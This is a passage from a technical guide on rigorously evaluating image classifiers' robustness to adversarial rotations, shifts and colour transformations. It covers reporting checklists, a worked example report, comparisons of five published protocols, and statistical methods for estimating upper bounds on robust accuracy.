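1. The parameter box and the sampler. This means the range of each parameter, the distribution of the random draws, the order in which the transformations apply, and the software that resamples the image. Yang and colleagues, for example, used TensorFlow's interpolation and a separate differentiable version for gradient searches.
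2. The training attack and its budget, with step sizes and the rule for choosing which setting to train on.
3. Every test attack and its total queries per image, counting backward passes and tuning runs. The report should give both the limit and the number actually spent, because an attack that stops at the first failure spends little on a weak network. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack used anywhere from 183 to 7,566 queries per image, depending on the network and on how they measured the size of the pixel change.
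4. The budget curve, running to at least 100 times the training budget.
5. The reference search, with its spacing on each axis and the result of a refinement check.
6. The gap between accuracy under the training attack and the lowest accuracy that all the searches together produce.
7. The seeds, listed separately for training and for the attack.
8. The words "upper bound" beside the figure, or "at most" in a sentence.

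A report can easily leave out the order of the transformations. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* combines hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, which can be applied in 120 orders. One of its networks, trained with random orders, scored 69.9% when the test also used random orders and 66.0% when the attack searched for a harmful order. How the search moves through the box also matters. The paper's attack, which adjusts one parameter at a time, broke 19.8% of the images that this network had labelled correctly, while a version that moved all five parameters at once broke 9.0%.

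Networks that use randomness at test time need extra care with seeds. Engstrom and colleagues tried a defence that applies several random shifts and rotations to the input and outputs the most common label. With such a defence, the network can classify an image correctly at a given transformation setting in one run and wrongly in the next. The defence also widens the range of images the network sees, since it can rotate an image by up to 15 degrees after the attacker has already rotated it by 30, for a total of 45.

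### A model report

The invented test set from earlier sections has 1,000 images. The network is robust on 700 of them, fails on 1% of the box for 200, and fails on 20% for the remaining 100. Suppose that it labels every untransformed image correctly and that each failure region is a block with the same proportions as the box. A full report could then look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parameter box | Rotation within 30 degrees, then shifts within 3 pixels on each axis; uniform draws; bilinear interpolation; black fill |
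| Training attack | Worst-of-10, keeping the highest loss |
| Accuracy on untransformed images | 100% |
| Accuracy under the training attack | 89.2% (standard deviation over attack seeds: 0.5 points) |
| Budget curve, random draws | 83.4% at 40 draws, 74.0% at 160, 70.8% at 320, 70.0% at 1,000 |
| Reference search | 5 × 5 × 31 grid: 76.4% |
| Refinement | 9 × 9 × 61 grid: 70.0% |
| Further refinement | 17 × 17 × 121 grid on 100 random survivors: no failures |
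| All searches combined | At most 70.0% |
| Gap | 19.2 points |
| Total cost | At most 9.4 million queries |
| Training seeds | One network |

Robust accuracy on these 1,000 images is at most 70.0%, but the training attack alone would have given an estimate of 89.2%.

The 775-point grid does worse here than 1,000 random draws. A block that fills 1% of the box is 1.3 pixels wide along each shift axis, and the grid's shifts are 1.5 pixels apart, so about 64 of the 200 small blocks lie between grid points. Refining the grid lowers accuracy by 6.4 points, which shows that the coarser grid missed these blocks. The random draws and the finer grid break the same 300 images, which is better evidence of convergence than either result alone.

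The last refinement covers only 100 survivors, so even with zero failures among them, up to 3% of all survivors could fail, which would lower accuracy by about two points. Applying the figure to other images of the same kind also adds the sampling error of 1,000 images, about 2.8 points either way at 95% confidence.

### Five published protocols

The table below compares how five papers tested robustness to parametric transformations. The only one not yet described is *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* by Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), who trained networks on rotations and shifts using 500,000 unlabelled images that an ordinarily trained network had labelled first.

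| Evaluation | Training attack | Test attacks and budget per image | Reference search | Budget curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | One random setting, or worst-of-10 | One random setting; worst-of-10; 200 gradient steps | 775-point grid | One budget per attack |
| Yang and colleagues | One random setting, worst-of-10, worst-of-20, or S-PGD with 5 steps | S-PGD, number of steps not given | 775-point grid; 7,500 points for nine networks | Two grid sizes |
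| *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* | Worst-of-10, or an evolution strategy | Random draws and evolution strategies, 10 or 100 queries | 775-point grid for three parameters, none for six | Two budgets |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | One random setting, or worst-of-10 | Grid only | 775-point grid | None |
| *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* | Gradient ascent, 7 steps per parameter | The same attack, 10 steps per parameter, up to 5 rounds | Grid at one fixed order, as a side comparison | One budget in the main results |

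Four of the five used the same 775-point grid, so their main figures do not come from matched evaluation. The grid can still miss the worst transformation, but only Yang and colleagues checked it with a finer grid, which lowered their figures by 0.4 to 2.5 points. Changes of this size matter when the difference between two networks is small. The extra images raised Raghunathan and colleagues' grid accuracy by 3.2 points for random augmentation and by 1.2 points for worst-of-10 training. A finer grid could change the difference between two networks by about as much as the smaller gain.

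The main results in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* come from matched evaluation. The test attack is the training attack with ten steps instead of seven, and it stops as soon as it finds a failure. With five rounds over five parameters, it takes at most 250 gradient steps per image. Its steps are long enough to cross the whole range of each parameter, so it avoids the weakness of S-PGD with short steps.

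The paper also compares the attack with a grid search and finds that the gradient attack breaks more images. That is good evidence that the attack is stronger than a coarse grid in this box, but a weaker search can't show whether the attack has converged. The comparison also used only one of the 120 orders. The published figures could be close to the true values or well above them. Combining random draws, corners of the box and the gradient attack over many orders would help show which.

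Researchers should also disclose which images they used to choose networks and settings. The same paper keeps the version of each network with the best test accuracy, which can slightly favour the reported networks, as can Yang and colleagues' choice of penalty weights.

### Where the guidance comes from

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) described the general problem in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They called a network "obscured to the adversary" if it resists the attack used to approximate the worst case but not the worst case itself. They showed that this happens in practice by using gradient-free searches to reduce the accuracy of several published defences to almost zero.

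In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist based on experience with broken defences. Besides the advice on convergence and independent attacks described earlier, they recommend stating exactly what the attacker may change, publishing the attack's settings, releasing the code and the trained network, and combining attacks image by image. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, published in 2020, has no settings to tune, so two groups that test the same network should get nearly the same figure.

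*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) lists six measurable signs that an attack is failing, including missing gradients, a search that stops while the loss is still rising, and an attack that finds a misclassified point but returns a later one that the model classifies correctly. The last problem also occurs when an attack searches a box of transformation parameters. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, the attack's success rate was about two percentage points lower without the rule that stops it at the first misclassification.

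*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, by Zimmermann and colleagues, describes a test for weak attacks. The evaluator replaces the defended network's last layer with one that separates two classes. One class contains harmless versions of an image, and the other contains at least one planted version within the allowed limits. An adversarial example therefore exists, so an attack that often misses it is too weak. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test, while the stronger attacks that later broke those defences passed.

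All this advice concerns pixel changes. Most of it works in a parameter box, though some checks need a different reading:

| Check | In a parameter box |
|---|---|
| More queries should eventually change little | Holds, but false plateaus are common, so a second kind of search is necessary |
| A larger limit should never raise accuracy | Holds for boxes that contain one another |
| Very large changes should bring accuracy down to guessing | Holds for shifts, brightness and contrast, which can erase the image, but not for rotation or hue, which come full circle |
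| Gradient attacks should beat gradient-free ones | Often false, even for undefended networks, so a violation does not prove that training hid the gradients |
| The attack should keep any wrong label it passes through | Holds |
| Failures from other networks should not transfer better than direct attacks succeed | Holds, and each transferred setting takes only one query |
| The attack should find a planted failure | Holds, with a planted setting in place of a planted image |

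The planted test is more useful for S-PGD than for random draws. The size of the planted failure gives the chance that random draws will hit it, so no experiment is needed, but the result for S-PGD is not predictable.

AutoAttack cannot replace a search of the box. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* ranked ten leading pixel-trained CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and under two versions of its own attack, one using random orders and one searching for an order. The rank correlation with AutoAttack (1 means identical rankings) was 0.36 for random orders and 0.38 for searched orders. The correlation between the two versions was only 0.16. With ten networks these correlations are rough, but they suggest that leaving out the search for an order can change a ranking as much as changing the attack.

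### Scoring an attack against a pool

A gap in points depends on how much accuracy the network could lose, so it is hard to compare across networks. A ratio solves this. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy on untransformed images, $A_{\text{attack}}$ the accuracy under one attack, and $A_{\text{pool}}$ the accuracy when an image must survive every attack in a pool. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{A_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{A_0 - A_{\text{pool}}}.$$

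In the model report, worst-of-10 scores $10.8/30 = 36\%$ and 160 draws score 87%. The same kind of score appears in an earlier section, where the accuracy drop from each attack that takes less compute is given as a share of the grid's drop.

Scionis and colleagues (in *Adversarial Frontiers*, July 2026) use a version that covers all sizes of pixel change at once. They plot accuracy against the size of the allowed change and compare areas under the curves instead of single accuracies. They also publish the score for each query budget. The table gives averages over the 13 networks that they kept aside for testing:

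| Measure of the change | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all pixel changes ($\ell_1$) | 97.83% | 98.94% |
| Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) | 98.83% | 99.56% |
| Largest single change ($\ell_\infty$) | 99.29% | 99.57% |

These figures show what an evaluator gains by tripling the budget, and a table of robustness to rotations could include the same columns. A run with a larger budget continues the smaller one, so an evaluator can stop at 4,000 queries and resume later.

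Even with a high score, an attack can overstate accuracy by enough to matter in a ranking. For one ImageNet network, the 4,000-query combination scored 98.9% for the largest single change, but at the usual limit it measured 33.7% accuracy and AutoAttack measured 32.2%. The score also depends on which attacks are in the pool. S-PGD would score 100% if it were the only attack in the pool, but adding the 775-point grid lowers its score to 9% on the CIFAR-10 network that Yang and colleagues trained on transformed images. A report should therefore list the attacks in the pool beside the score. Scionis and colleagues' pool contains only gradient attacks, and they note that others, including searches over image transformations, could be added.

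To save queries when comparing a new defence with an established one, they suggest rejecting the new defence early if it already scores lower after 4,000 queries than the old one does after 12,000, since more queries can only lower its score. This is sensible, but the old defence's score is also an upper bound. A search outside the pool might lower it by more than it lowers the new defence's score, as happened when the grid search reversed the ranking of Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks.

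Which of two networks ranks higher can also change with the size of the limit. When Scionis and colleagues varied the allowed Euclidean length, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking. In a parameter box, results for smaller limits take almost no extra computation. A grid over 30 degrees contains the grid over 10 degrees, so an evaluator who logs the result at every point can compute both accuracies from one run.

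### A curve that is still falling

In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network that had never trained on adversarial examples. Its units behave like coupled oscillators and start from a random state. The changes are to pixels, and the attack in the headline is the version of AutoAttack for networks with randomness. As a check, they ran PGD with more and more steps, and also attacked their network with images built to fool a different one:

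| Limit on the change | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Images built on another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single change, 8/255 | 79.80% | 77.90% | 76.51% | 76.10% | 70.59% |
| Euclidean length, 0.5 | 82.32% | 82.28% | 82.26% | 82.11% | 78.52% |

Habibi and colleagues read the steady fall in the first row as a good sign, because the attack keeps finding failures and has not levelled off too early. The fall shows that the gradients carry some information, since steps in useless directions would not help. It also shows that the attack had not converged at 10, 20 or 50 steps, but it cannot show where the curve ends. The last doubling removed 0.41 points, so the curve looks nearly flat, but the last column is 5.5 points lower.

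The attack in the second row would pass a test for convergence, because ten times as many steps lowered accuracy by only 0.21 points. Yet images built on another network lowered it by another 3.6 points. Both curves, one falling and the other flat, therefore ended well above an accuracy figure that was already available.

An attack that uses the network's own gradients should do at least as well as one that never sees the network. When it does worse, it is missing failures. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower their headline figure of 76.63%, but they still compare it with 71.29% for the best earlier defence of this kind. Combining their own attacks image by image would give at most 70.59%, which is below that earlier figure. The earlier defence might also lose accuracy under the same treatment, so which of the two is more robust remains unknown.

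The mistake may come from confusing two checks. Accuracy should keep falling to zero as the allowed change grows. With the allowed change fixed, accuracy should level off as the number of steps grows. If it is still falling, the true accuracy is lower than the last value measured.

### Cost and comparability

The main objection to a reference search is its cost. As with refining a grid, an evaluator can limit the expensive search to a random subset of the images that survive the cheap attack. If the cheap attack gives accuracy $A_{\text{cheap}}$ and a share $s$ of $m$ sampled survivors also pass the reference search, the estimate and its standard error are

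$$\hat{A}_{\text{ref}} = A_{\text{cheap}}\, s, \qquad \text{SE} \approx A_{\text{cheap}}\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{m}}.$$

For the network that scored 89.87% under S-PGD and 69.74% on the grid, $s$ is about 0.78 if the grid also breaks every image that S-PGD broke. With 500 survivors, the standard error is then 1.7 points, which is small enough to detect a 20-point gap. The subset needs at most 387,500 queries, which take 16 minutes at the ResNet-50 speed quoted earlier, compared with about five and a half hours for the full grid.

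The subset must be random, because an evaluator who picks images that look difficult will overstate the gap. Even a random subset may contain too many fragile images by chance, so the estimate from it may not be an upper bound for the whole test set. To account for this, the evaluator can add 1.64 standard errors to the estimate and report the result, here 72.5%, as a 95% upper limit.

A subset of the test images cannot settle close comparisons. Suppose the attack fools exactly one of two networks on 10% of the images. If both networks are tested on the same 1,000 images, the difference in their robust accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so a one-point lead could easily be due to chance. Using all 10,000 images lowers the standard error to about 0.3 points.

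Reporting the older attack's result in its own row beside the combined figure lets readers compare it with earlier papers. It also answers researchers who object that a new, stronger test makes their figures look worse than those in older tables. For rotations and shifts, the 775-point grid is the natural choice for this row, since four of the five papers above used it. Raghunathan and colleagues list earlier results from Engstrom and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues next to their own in this way, and note that those papers used smaller networks.

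Using the same attack on two networks is not enough to make the comparison fair, because the same search can overstate one network's robustness much more than the other's. If the older networks are public, it is better to run the new search on them too, as two groups did in 2020 with the defence against Wasserstein attacks. If they are not public, the table should list the older figure with "at most" in front of it.
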